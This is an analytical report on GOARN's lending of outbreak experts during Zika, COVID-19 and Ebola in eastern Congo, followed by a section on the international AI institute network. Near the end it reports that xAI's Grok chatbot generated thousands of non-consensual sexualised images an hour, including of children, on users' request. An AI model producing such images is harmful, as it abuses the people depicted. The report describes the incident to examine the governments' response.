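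The World Health Assembly had approved the contingency fund in May 2015, with a target of $100 million to be spent at the Director-General's discretion. Country offices had told the Panel that they waited for emergency money while they had almost none, and the fund addressed that weakness. But it depends on voluntary contributions, and its full target only equals the cost of the response plan that Chan announced on 1 August 2014. By the end of 2014, the US Congress had approved $5.4 billion for Ebola. The fund can pay for early flights, tests and staff, but a large epidemic would soon exhaust it.

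CDC went further towards solving the staffing problem. In June 2015 it launched the Global Rapid Response Team. According to Stehling-Ariza and colleagues, the team has 18 dedicated responders, including epidemiologists, logisticians and team leaders, who can leave at once and stay for up to six months. More than 400 other CDC employees keep their ordinary jobs and are on call for two months a year. CDC staggers these months so that at least 50 people with a similar mix of skills are always available. Before each on-call month begins, the employees' supervisors agree to release them.

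CDC can agree in advance to release responders because it employs everyone on the list, whereas GOARN starts looking for a willing employer only after a request arrives. The permanent responders also reduce the handover problem, since one of them can lead a team for months while others come and go. In return, CDC must pay 18 salaries even in years without a major epidemic and train several hundred people who may never travel.

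Between September 2015 and December 2016 the team made 291 deployments totalling 10,148 person-days, or about 21 people at work on an average day. Its first responders reached Haiti two days after a hurricane in October 2016. But Zika took up 65% of the team's time, and more than half of the Zika work was at CDC's headquarters in Atlanta. Most of the remaining Zika work was in US territories and associated states. These first 16 months therefore show that CDC could quickly find its own staff for an American emergency, but they are weaker evidence of how many it would send abroad if another epidemic on the scale of West Africa's coincided with one at home.

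A roster of more than 400 people still did not have enough Portuguese speakers when yellow fever broke out in Angola in 2016. CDC's usual specialists were busy with Zika, so the team sent 15 people in their place, including some who spoke Spanish instead.

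## COVID-19, when every lender needed its own experts

Zika had tied up specialists at CDC, but COVID-19 tied up specialists at nearly every GOARN partner at once. Lending experts works much like insurance, since members who are safe help the one in trouble and expect the same in return. In a pandemic, almost every member is in trouble at the same time, so few can spare experts to lend.

Suppose ten countries each employ 20 outbreak experts and need ten of them for ordinary work. If an outbreak in one country means it needs 60 experts, it is 40 short, but the other nine can spare 90 between them. If the outbreak reaches all ten, they need 600 experts and have 200. They can still move a few people to where they would do the most good, but lending cannot supply the missing 400.

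COVID-19 did not reach every country at the same time, though. According to WHO (2023), countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases when it declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On 17 February, WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) still listed 794 cases in 25 other countries, compared with 70,635 in China. Most lenders were safe, and for a few weeks GOARN could work as its founders had intended. Then the virus spread through Europe, whose institutions had made almost 900 of the network's deployments in its first 20 years, according to UN Bonn's *Two Decades Tackling Global Health Emergencies Together*.

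### How many experts GOARN sent

Between January 2020 and May 2023, GOARN sent 249 experts to 46 countries and areas to help with COVID-19, according to Salmon and colleagues. Most went in the first two years; CDC counted 210 experts from about 40 partners by December 2021. GOARN had more than 250 partners at the time, so only about one in six had lent anyone.

By May 2023 governments had reported about 765 million COVID-19 cases and almost seven million deaths to the WHO. GOARN sent one expert for every three million cases, compared with one for every 30 or so cases of Ebola in West Africa. The comparison is crude, because an Ebola case takes far more expert work than most cases of COVID-19, and most countries relied almost entirely on their own staff during the pandemic. But the absolute number was also small, little more than a quarter of the number of people GOARN had sent to three West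 African countries for Ebola.

The best records cover the Western Pacific, whose 89 pandemic deployments sent 72 experts to 12 countries and areas. The experts spent a total of 4,558 days in the field, an average of fewer than four people at a time for a region of 1.9 billion.

Salmon and colleagues put the region's share of GOARN's worldwide effort at 36%, but they divided 89 regional deployments by 249 experts worldwide. Counting experts in both figures gives 72 out of 249, or 29%. However, GOARN has sometimes labelled deployments as experts, and if the 249 are deployments, 36% would be correct.

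Deployments to the region fell from 24 in the first quarter of 2020 to two in the second, as governments closed their borders. A one-off joint mission to China in the first quarter, with nine members from outside both China and the WHO, accounts for part of the fall. Without those nine, deployments would still have fallen from about 15 to two. The records do not show how much of this drop came from closed borders and how much from governments that stopped asking for experts or partners that stopped offering them. Deployments then partly recovered, to nine in the second half of 2020, 30 in 2021 and 24 in 2022.

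Three countries received 70 of the 89 deployments: Papua New Guinea (29), the Philippines (22) and China (19). The Philippines hosts the WHO's regional office, and some of the experts sent there worked for that office on other countries' problems. The experts sent to China took part in two joint missions to study the outbreak. Papua New Guinea therefore probably got the most help with its own response.

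### What changed for lenders and experts

Senior experts who would normally have gone abroad stayed home because their own countries needed them, so GOARN sent some people with very little international field experience. Some focal points also had to be told that deployments were still possible. A coordinator can easily correct that misunderstanding but can do little when a hospital has no one to spare.

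Even the UK's rapid support team, whose main job is to send people abroad, lent fewer of them during COVID-19. *GOARN Deployments* (Carmichael, 2021) lists the team's missions from 2017 onwards. The team sent 31 people through GOARN to help with the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, but only nine for COVID-19. Carmichael does not explain the difference, but Britain's own epidemic is the most likely reason. The last new country on the list is Tajikistan, in June 2020. That mission used scarce staff efficiently, since two people assessed the country's testing and advised against sending a whole laboratory.

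Each expert who did travel left work undone at home. Thérèse Kearns was analysing COVID-19 data for First Nations communities in Australia when GOARN's request for epidemiologists reached her in July 2020. WHO's *International outbreak experts deployed to Papua New Guinea* (2020) reports that she flew to Port Moresby within four weeks. After a compulsory quarantine, she helped strengthen the country's case tracking, including in a remote western province. Her mission lasted seven weeks, and for at least that long the Australian programme went without an epidemiologist who had more than 15 years of experience.

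Quarantine made short missions inefficient, since two weeks of isolation would take up half of a four-week stay but only a quarter of an eight-week one. The WHO also began asking for longer stays because the emergency dragged on. The regional median of 36 days understates the change because it includes the first China mission, which lasted only nine days. In most quarters of the pandemic, the median stay was longer than GOARN's usual four to eight weeks.

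Help could still arrive quickly when a government wanted it and a flight could be arranged. Kiribati, a Pacific country of about 110,000 people, had kept its borders shut for almost two years when it admitted a chartered flight from Fiji in January 2022. Of the 54 passengers, 36 tested positive on arrival. The virus soon spread beyond quarantine and began to infect health workers. *One response* (Laurie, Leong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the health ministry asked for infection control specialists on 1 February and that a five-person team left on another chartered flight on 12 February. One member came through GOARN, and the others came from the WHO, the Pacific Community (a regional intergovernmental body) and the private company International SOS.

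The team found that the two main hospitals on the most populated island were not keeping infectious patients apart from others and were short of protective equipment. It helped staff set up separate treatment areas, daily supply distribution and training in using masks and gowns safely. The specialists also addressed a problem which was not part of the original request. Airport and dock workers were fainting in heavy coveralls, so the specialists had them switch to light gowns and goggles.

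Laurie and colleagues conclude that this work prevented infections in hospitals and reduced the spread of the virus outside them. They may be right, but they give no infection figures from before and after the visit, and they belong to organisations that sent or received the team. Their account is therefore better evidence of the practical changes than of the effect on the epidemic.

Kiribati also benefited from having its first wave two years after Europe's, when other countries had vaccines and experienced staff. A pandemic affects every member of a network but peaks at different times in different places, so a country that has just passed its peak may have people to lend to one that is approaching it. This leaves some room for mutual aid, though much less than in an ordinary outbreak, because an institution has to believe its own next wave is far enough away before it lends staff.

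### Two missions to China

The first joint mission took place in February 2020, when most of the lenders were still safe. WHO-China Joint Mission (2020) lists 25 members. Eleven came from institutions in mainland China, two from Hong Kong and three from the WHO. The other nine came from Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The team's task was to learn quickly from China's response so that China and other countries could plan their next steps.

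Over nine days the members visited hospitals, disease control centres, railway stations and a food market in Beijing, Sichuan and Guangdong. Only selected members went on to Wuhan, where the outbreak had started. They had one day of visits and meetings there, which included a hospital and a temporary ward in a sports centre. The members relied on official reports, discussions with Chinese experts and what they saw, so they could do little to check the official case counts.

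However, the mission submitted its report quickly, on 28 February, four days after the visit ended. It warned that much of the world was not yet ready "in mindset and materially" to do what China had done. The warning was correct and reached other governments while most still had few cases. It is not known how many acted on it.

The report also shows how many people a large outbreak needs. In Wuhan, more than 1,800 teams of at least five people each were tracing contacts. Over 40,000 health workers had come from other parts of China, about 160 times as many people as GOARN sent worldwide in more than three years. This mutual aid was possible because 77% of China's confirmed cases were in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and most other provinces had staff to spare. China also had a single government that could presumably order hospitals to release people, which the WHO cannot do.

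The second mission, to study how the virus first reached humans, went much less smoothly. The World Health Assembly called for it in May 2020, but the team did not reach Wuhan until 14 January 2021. UN News (2021) reported that the team had 34 members. Ten were international experts who later answered questions at WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021). They had 28 days in China but could work face to face with their Chinese colleagues for only 14 of them, and they met online during quarantine.

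Chinese scientists had prepared much of the material before the visitors came. Together they reviewed records of more than 76,000 patients with fever, pneumonia or similar symptoms in the months before the outbreak, and of 174 confirmed cases from December 2019. They also had results from over 900 swabs taken at the market linked to many early patients. But the visitors did not get all the raw data they wanted. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led them, blamed privacy laws, lack of time and the difficulty of extracting records from hundreds of clinics.

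The team ranked a laboratory accident as the least likely of four explanations. It had not audited any laboratory, relying instead on long discussions with staff and managers. Ben Embarek said that this had never been the main focus of the study and the ranking could change with new evidence.

The report drew criticism as soon as it appeared on 30 March. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the laboratory explanation needed further investigation and that the experts had described difficulty getting raw data, according to Axios' *WHO chief* (2021). In a joint statement (the UK government's *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*), fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Australia, complained that the study had started far too late and lacked complete, original data and samples.

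Radio Free Asia's *China Hits Out at Critics* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that the researchers had received full access to the data they requested, and accused its critics of politicising the search. Liang Wannian, who had co-led the first mission and co-wrote the second report, said both sides had worked from the same data. Ben Embarek's account is hard to reconcile with full access, and he had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since he spent much of the briefing praising his Chinese colleagues. WHO (2025) reported in June that an advisory group of 27 experts thought the evidence pointed towards an animal source. China had still not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, or the details WHO had requested about market animals and laboratory safety.

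China had good reason to show visitors its response in February 2020. A year later, visitors were asking questions whose answers might embarrass China. GOARN helped supply capable people for both visits, but China decided what they could see, and a longer list of experts would not have changed that.

### Remote advisers, nearby lenders and lists of names

Salmon and colleagues recommend that senior experts advise field teams remotely. This would address the shortage by taking less of each expert's time. A specialist who gives five hours a week to a seven-week mission spends 35 hours on it. If she travels and works 40 hours a week, she spends 280, and may also have to quarantine. A hospital that cannot release her for seven weeks might manage without her for an hour a day. GOARN could also send less experienced people into the field, because they could call a senior expert when they needed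 help.

There is little evidence on how well remote support works. The only remote adviser in the Western Pacific records assisted a team of two in Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, and nobody has published an assessment of the result. Remote work may have been more common elsewhere, since CDC describes the 210 experts as giving both direct and remote support, but it does not say how many gave each kind. GOARN used remote support again in 2025, during a measles outbreak in Mongolia. WHO says a remote clinical deployment came first and targeted support inside the country followed, but it does not describe the effect of either. On the same page, WHO credits GOARN with helping Mongolia avert a large measles outbreak only a year earlier, so its judgements of success need some caution.

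The virus laboratories that cooperated by telephone during SARS are still the better precedent, although they had their own samples and equipment. Some of the work in Kiribati would have been hard to do remotely, because the specialists demonstrated safe practice on the wards. Marion Koopmans, a virologist on the second China mission, said the two weeks in one room allowed the members to get to know each other and work well together. Remote advice is probably most useful where a capable local team already exists and needs an answer more than extra staff.

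Lending within a region should cut travel time and may simplify visas. Salmon and Effler record 86 COVID-19 deployments into the Western Pacific, of which 39 (45%) came from inside the region. During SARS, 22 of 78 (28%) did, although a WHO page puts the regional contribution at 30 rather than 22. Some of these people were the WHO's own staff in Manila. Nobody has compared how long regional and distant experts took to arrive.

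Neighbouring countries are also the most likely to have the same outbreak at the same time. A network that relied mainly on neighbours would respond faster to small emergencies but less effectively to large ones. Australia could help Papua New Guinea in 2020 partly because it had kept its own case numbers low, which nobody could have counted on.

Salmon and colleagues offer no evidence that institutions with the rosters they recommend sent more experts during the pandemic, or sent them sooner. A roster helps institutions find experts faster, but in 2020 many already knew who their best people were and could not spare them. To be useful in a pandemic, a roster would have to show who is available that month, and partners would have to update it as each wave passed.

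## Ebola in eastern Congo, 2018 to 2020 and 2026

Experts sent to eastern Congo may be unable to reach patients, because armed groups have fought there for about three decades and many residents distrust the government and the outsiders who work with it. The region has had two large Ebola epidemics, one from 2018 to 2020 and another that began in 2026.

The Zaire species of Ebola virus caused the 2018 to 2020 outbreak. It had also caused the West African epidemic, and scientists had a vaccine for it. Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative, caused the 2026 outbreak. For 2026, the table uses the 17 November count from WHO (2026), which covers only confirmed cases in Congo, while the 2018 to 2020 total includes some probable cases.

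| | 2018 to 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,470 in almost 23 months | 11,613 in the first six months |
| Deaths | 2,287 | 5,678 |
| Time from Congo's declaration to an international emergency | 50 weeks | One day |
| Vaccine | More than 300,000 people vaccinated | None licensed for this virus |
| Treatment | Two antibody drugs, proven in 2019 | None proven |

By 24 November 2026 the totals had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths. Only the West African epidemic was larger, with more than twice as many cases.

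### Vaccines and violence, 2018 to 2020

Congo declared the earlier outbreak in North Kivu province on 1 August 2018, and vaccination began within days. Health workers vaccinated each patient's contacts and then the contacts of those contacts, a method called ring vaccination. Guineans who had worked on the vaccine's trial in West Africa came to give injections and train Congolese colleagues. An early WHO analysis estimated that the vaccine was 97.5% effective, and a later study by Epicentre, the research arm of MSF, estimated 84%. In a trial of four treatments, about a third of the patients given either of two antibody drugs died, compared with half of those given an older drug.

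Responders therefore had much better tools than in West Africa, yet the epidemic lasted almost two years, in large part because of violence. In February 2019 attackers struck MSF's treatment centres in Katwa and Butembo, and MSF suspended its work in both. In April gunmen killed Richard Mouzoko, a Cameroonian epidemiologist whom the WHO had sent to a hospital in Butembo. The WHO counted about 390 attacks on health facilities in Congo during 2019, which killed 11 health workers and patients. After an attack, teams often went days without tracing contacts or vaccinating people, which gave the virus time to spread.

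The danger also kept some of the best-qualified people away. In 2018 the US government withdrew CDC's experts from the area around Beni, then the centre of the outbreak, because it considered the area too dangerous. The experts kept advising from the capital, more than 1,500 kilometres away. CDC had the staff and wanted to help, so a longer roster or faster contracts would not have put its experts in Beni.

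The UK's rapid support team sent 31 people, which is the clearest figure for GOARN's contribution. A total for all partners is harder to find, as is an estimate of how many infections GOARN's experts prevented.

### Sexual abuse by response workers

In September 2020, The New Humanitarian and the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that more than 50 women had accused Ebola workers of sexual exploitation and abuse. Many said men had demanded sex in return for a job. The WHO's Director-General appointed an independent commission, which published its findings a year later.

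The commission identified 83 alleged perpetrators and established that the WHO had employed 21 of them during the response. They included foreigners, but most were Congolese on temporary contracts. Nine women said they had been raped. The commission blamed negligent individuals and failures in how the WHO was organised. WHO officials tended to dismiss complaints that were not in writing, and declined to investigate one case because the woman was not a "beneficiary" of the WHO's help.

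No GOARN expert has been publicly identified among the 83, but some may have been involved. People who deploy through GOARN sign a WHO consultant's contract, so the commission could have counted them as WHO employees. The pattern it found suggests that the greatest risk came from men who could hire local people quickly and with little supervision, but a visiting epidemiologist who chooses drivers or interviewers has the same power.

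GOARN mainly checks candidates' qualifications and experience. The UN's shared database, ClearCheck, lists people who left UN organisations after findings of sexual misconduct or while allegations were pending, so it is unlikely to include a hospital doctor who has never worked for the UN. Only the doctor's home institution would know about earlier complaints, so before accepting an offer, GOARN would need the institution to disclose them.

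Discipline is also split between two organisations. The WHO can end an expert's contract and refuse to take him back, but his salary and career depend on his employer at home. If the WHO doesn't share its findings with that employer, he may simply return to his old job. Short missions make discipline harder, because he may leave the country before the woman finds out where to complain. The WHO and each partner could agree before any deployment on who investigates, who receives the findings and how long the expert must remain available for questions.

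By 2026 responders took sexual abuse more seriously, at least in their plans. Africa CDC and WHO's *Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Continental Preparedness and Response Plan* (2026) devotes one of its 14 parts to preventing it. But more than three months after the outbreak began, officials were still finalising the plan for Congo itself. According to WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026), responders had by then briefed 396 people in three provinces and reached 962 community members. Coverage still had gaps across the affected areas, so many women probably did not know how to report an abuser.

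### A prompt alarm in 2026

On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about a deadly unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province. Four health workers there had died within four days. Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May, after a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus. The WHO's Director-General declared an international emergency the next day, without waiting for the committee of outside experts, which first met on 19 May.

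By then the virus had been spreading for weeks. WHO (2026) describes a four-week gap between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, although the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. Influenza-like illnesses were circulating at the same time, so doctors had little reason to suspect Ebola. GeneXpert, a common automated testing system, can't detect Bundibugyo virus, and Africa CDC and WHO say that such gaps in testing delayed confirmation by several days.

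On 21 May Congo had 83 confirmed and 746 suspected cases. By 10 August it had 4,449 confirmed, already more than in the whole of the earlier epidemic. *WHO calls for support during DRC’s biggest Ebola outbreak* (Liu, 2026) quotes a WHO email describing the outbreak as "outpacing the response". At the outbreak's recent peak, the country was confirming more than 90 cases a day.

The epidemic then stopped accelerating but did not shrink much. Congo had recorded 5,584 confirmed cases by 23 August and 8,728 by 6 October, or about 500 new cases a week, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). From then until 17 November, the average was about 480 a week. Cases had fallen steeply in some early centres, such as Mongbwalu, while the virus spread to new districts.

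A late declaration was one of the main complaints about the Ebola response in West Africa. In 2026 the declaration came almost as early as it could have, and the epidemic still became the second largest on record. An early declaration is worth having, but this is good evidence that it can't make up for delayed detection and poor access to patients.

### What GOARN sent in 2026

There appears to be no public record of the original requests for assistance in the 2026 epidemic, how many experts GOARN has sent, or how long they took to arrive. The WHO's August report lists GOARN among about a dozen groups providing experts, laboratory support, logistics and other help, but gives no figures for any of them.

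The first responders the WHO counted were health ministry and WHO staff, not experts borrowed through GOARN. By 18 May, 38 people had gone from Kinshasa to Bunia, the capital of Ituri, 20 from the ministry and 18 from the WHO.

The best indication of what GOARN needed comes from ECDC (2026), which said in May that it was discussing with GOARN the possible deployment of experts in infection prevention, epidemiology, surveillance and risk communication. It also said that some of its staff had been working in cooperation with GOARN at Africa CDC's headquarters in Addis Ababa since 19 May. That was four days after Congo's declaration, but these staff belonged to the EU's own Health Task Force and were in an office in Ethiopia, so the date is weak evidence of how fast GOARN could get a contact tracer to Ituri.

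If the Western Pacific's count of nine experts by September covers every emergency, partners in that region sent at most nine people to Congo through GOARN by then.

Many other experts came by different routes. China Daily's *China CDC experts join intl Ebola fight* reports that China sent two teams totalling ten specialists to Congo, and two more people to a joint Africa CDC and WHO team in Uganda. The EU sent experts to the WHO and UNICEF in Bunia and Butembo through its ReliefEU programme, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). The continental plan calls for surge teams and a roster of responders whose qualifications have already been checked, but its list of abbreviations doesn't include GOARN.

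That omission alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with GOARN being one supplier among several in this response. The joint team in Uganda, which became fully operational on 29 June, now does part of the coordinating that GOARN was founded to do. This may well be an improvement, since African institutions have more influence over the joint team than over GOARN. But the arrangement also means that several organisations may be asking the same few French-speaking epidemiologists for help.

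### Where more experts would help

Some of the shortages in August were ones experts could ease. Health workers investigated nearly all alerts about possible cases in three provinces, but only 67% in Ituri, where most of the patients were. They saw 64% of known contacts in Haut-Uélé and 46% in Bas-Uélé, against a target of 95%. Ebola had infected 155 health workers and killed 45 of them, so hospitals needed more people who could teach infection control.

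Visiting experts would mostly have to train and supervise others, because there was far too much work for them to do themselves. On 17 August responders had 24,332 contacts to follow. If one person can visit 15 contacts a day, visiting them all daily would take more than 1,600 people, nearly all of whom would have to be local.

In September the WHO warned that the country was also running short of health workers for its treatment centres, as ABC News' *Congo is running short of health workers* (2026) reports. GOARN could help to find a few experienced clinicians, and the WHO's Emergency Medical Teams could bring more. But strikes were also hampering the response, according to Euronews' *Deadliest Ebola outbreak in Congo’s history reaches 11,000 cases* (2026), and sending foreign clinicians could not resolve them.

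Other capacity had grown quickly, and some of it was idle. Congo went from two Ebola laboratories to 22, which could test more than 3,000 samples a day but received fewer than 500. About a third of treatment beds were empty, although several centres in Ituri were full and Haut-Uélé had no standard treatment centre. Responders followed up 21% of listed contacts in May and more than 80% in August. Yet in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 of the 720 deaths were outside treatment centres.

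More laboratory scientists would therefore have made little difference by August. The hard part was finding sick people early and getting them to accept care. Some of the deaths outside treatment centres happened in ordinary hospitals and clinics, so refusal of care explains only some of these deaths. Missed diagnoses and a lack of ambulances probably explain some of the others.

### Obstacles that experts cannot remove

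Fighting restricted the movement of investigation teams and laboratory samples from the start of the response. In May the emergency committee recommended that affected countries negotiate security corridors for responders and patients. In August AFC/M23, a rebel alliance that controls part of eastern Congo, announced limits on travel to and from affected areas under government control. In November WHO (2026) described rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response and was still calling for better security. An epidemiologist can't negotiate safe passage with an armed group, and sending more people into a dangerous district puts more people at risk.

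Mistrust is partly within responders' control. WHO (2026) reported three recent security incidents in late May, amid attacks on health facilities and resistance from residents in Ituri. In Mutumbi, a village near Bunia, a family held up a burial for more than 24 hours because relatives believed that a body bag would condemn the dead person's soul. WHO's *Reconciling Ebola response and community needs to prevent transmission* (2026) explains that the local funeral rite involves lying on the body to express love, which is extremely dangerous with Ebola. An anthropologist might help design a burial that the family could accept, but the family also has to trust whoever proposes it, and a stranger on a six-week mission is seldom the best person to do that.

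The lack of a proven vaccine against Bundibugyo virus is a problem for researchers and manufacturers. In August an international group that manages vaccine stocks released 70,000 doses of the Zaire vaccine, 20,000 for a trial against Bundibugyo virus and 50,000 for frontline workers. A University of Oxford vaccine made for Bundibugyo virus had its first volunteer on 24 July, and Moderna's candidate followed in Canada on 4 August. Manufacturers had already stockpiled about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine, which will save time if it works. Doctors were also testing an antibody treatment and the antiviral drug remdesivir at five sites. GOARN could supply people to help run such trials, but the trials would still take months.

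Even so, the lack of a vaccine can't be the whole explanation. Uganda faced the same virus without one and had only 20 confirmed cases and one probable case. It followed up every identified contact and discharged its last patient on 16 July. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised Uganda's rapid control of the disease. The comparison is not a fair test of the two governments, because Uganda knew of its first case almost at once and its officials could travel safely. But it suggests that isolation and contact tracing can stop Bundibugyo virus without a vaccine where health workers can reach people.

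The response was short of cash. Africa CDC and the WHO sought $518 million for June to November, according to WHO (2026). Donors soon pledged around $498 million, but Health Policy Watch's *WHO and Africa CDC launch joint Ebola response plan* quotes the head of Africa CDC as saying that less than $3 million had reached the affected countries in early June. Responders need cash to pay burial teams, and a lack of it can also hold up GOARN, because the WHO has to pay for GOARN experts' travel.

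### The US withdrawal from the WHO

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States, then the WHO's largest funder, to leave the organization. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. In May 2025 member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed. The WHO also planned to cut roughly a quarter of its 9,400 posts by the middle of 2026, so staff were leaving just as the Ebola epidemic began. It is unclear how many of the lost posts supported GOARN, but the network can do little without WHO staff.

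GOARN also lost much of its ability to call on CDC, the largest outside supplier of staff in the Western Pacific records. In January 2025 the US government told CDC staff to stop working with the WHO. When the US withdrawal from the WHO took effect, the government said it had recalled its personnel from WHO offices and left the WHO's technical groups. A CDC epidemiologist on a GOARN mission would have to sign a WHO contract and report to a WHO supervisor, which is hard to reconcile with that policy.

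CDC still helped in 2026, and describes working with health ministries and international partners on surveillance, laboratory testing and infection control. VOA (2026), the US government's broadcaster, reports an initial $23 million in direct aid to the region. Whether any CDC employee travelled through GOARN is not public. Congo may therefore have lost fewer American experts than GOARN did. But experts who come under a separate agreement don't automatically share GOARN's line of command. CDC also loses a way into countries that would accept a WHO team but have not invited Americans. It may have fewer people to send by any route, because it planned to cut about 2,400 jobs in 2025 and later reversed only some of the cuts.

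Other American institutions can still belong to GOARN because its members are institutions rather than countries. California's health department joined the day after the withdrawal took effect, and Illinois's followed within weeks. But state health departments exist to protect their own residents, and few have nearly as much experience with Ebola as CDC. Membership keeps them informed about outbreaks abroad, which may be the main reason they joined.

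## The AI institute network and proposals to give it a crisis role

The United States has left the WHO, but it still belongs to the international network of AI institutes, which it helped found in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The members cooperate on how to test advanced AI systems. Nothing they have published gives the network a role in an emergency, although several researchers and commentators think it should have one.

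### From AI safety to measurement

Governments agreed to create the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) quotes the network's aim to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". In San Francisco that November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued a short mission statement covering research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and support for countries with less experience. All four commitments are plans, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can withhold a test result without breaking them.

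The United States was the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The early work covered AI-generated content, tests of large general-purpose models and risk assessment. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

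Since then the network has mostly produced advice on running tests well. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, set out in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and report how uncertain the results are. Its first full best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July and is for independent evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark.

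That document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that act on their own, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. Government officials would need all three if an agent had just broken into a company's computers. The members intend to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

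Some of the shorter papers that members published alongside it would be more useful in a crisis. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask which decision a result will inform, and to run a quick test before a thorough one. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Institutes helping each other with a dangerous model would probably have to exchange those details, so they would need a secure way to do it.

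The members ran their first joint test before the San Francisco launch, where the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the findings. The test examined how a model performed in several languages, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Judging by the best-practice document, institutes must apply the same scoring rules, agree how far each may adapt its questions to the model, and keep good records to get comparable results. Each can presumably do this with its own staff, on its own computers and on a date that suits it. Joint tests therefore give institutes good practice in working to a common method but little in responding to another country's urgent request.

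### What members have not promised each other

The mission statement contains no duty to help another member, no list of emergency contacts, no shared budget and no roster of experts. Neither the announcement of the new name nor the February points of agreement add any of these. The best-practice document covers only testing.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the network also lacked a secretariat, dedicated funding and formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it was better described as a group of separate bodies than as a single organisation. The UK now fills part of this gap as coordinator, with responsibility for organising meetings and getting documents finished.

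Members may also have private arrangements. Officials who meet several times a year presumably have each other's telephone numbers, and governments have good reasons not to publish an emergency contact list. But no AI institute appears to have published terms for lending a tester to another institute, whereas a GOARN partner can read in advance who will pay for a mission and whom its expert will answer to.

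The UK is probably in the best position to lend experts. Its AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of funding at the present rate. The same package included £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, so some of Britain's relevant experts will work outside the institute.

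The institute names seven areas of research, from cyber attacks to human influence, so even a technical staff of 100, divided evenly, would have only about 14 people in each. Lending five people for six weeks would take only 5% of that staff. But if all five were specialists in cyber attacks, their team would lose more than a third of its members, probably when British ministers also wanted its advice.

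Current official staff numbers for the other institutes are harder to find. Singapore's setup funding doesn't show how many testers its institute could release in a given week. Kenya and other members with less experience of testing frontier models may be more likely to borrow testers than to lend them.

Some of the UK institute's value also comes from access that it cannot share freely. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. A British tester could explain to colleagues in Nairobi or Tokyo how to examine such a model, but she would need the company's agreement to let them use it or to pass on what she had learned in confidence.

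### What governments lacked in the Grok scandal

In the month that the network changed its name, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, discovered that they could upload a photograph of a real person and tell the chatbot to undress them. Grok was soon producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, including images of children. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. A year earlier, the network's members had announced $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including safeguards against non-consensual deepfakes, but funding research did not give them a way to stop the images.

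Just Security's commentary *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how governments responded. It argues for more international coordination, so it may overemphasize how disjointed the response was. But the actions it lists did vary, and half of the governments that took them do not belong to the AI institute network.

| Government | Action against Grok, xAI or X, the social network that offers Grok | In the AI institute network? |
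|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Banned Grok | No |
| Indonesia | Banned Grok | No |
| India | Demanded reports on compliance | No |
| Brazil | Chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action | No |
| United Kingdom | Communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation | Yes |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's offices in Paris | Yes |
| European Union | Ordered X to preserve internal documents about Grok | Yes |
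| United States | California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | Yes |

In the end xAI stopped Grok from making such images in places where they were illegal. Users elsewhere could still make them.

Governments lacked authority outside their own borders. Indonesia could ban Grok for Indonesians but could not make xAI change it for anyone else. The company's selective compliance suggests that it had the technical means to stop the sexualised images and used them where the law left it little choice. Just Security says the problem was a lack of channels for a rapid joint response. But governments had enough information, since major jurisdictions reacted within days to something that was happening in public, and they did not need an expert to tell them that sexualised images of children were harmful.

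Britain is the clearest case, because it had a well-funded institute as well as a regulator with legal powers. Westminster Brief records an exchange in Parliament in which Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that the institute's testing of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The minister replied by promising to enforce the law. Dodds's remark doesn't show that the institute had tested this feature or missed the problem. But when ministers had to explain how Britain would deal with the images, they cited the law rather than the institute's work.

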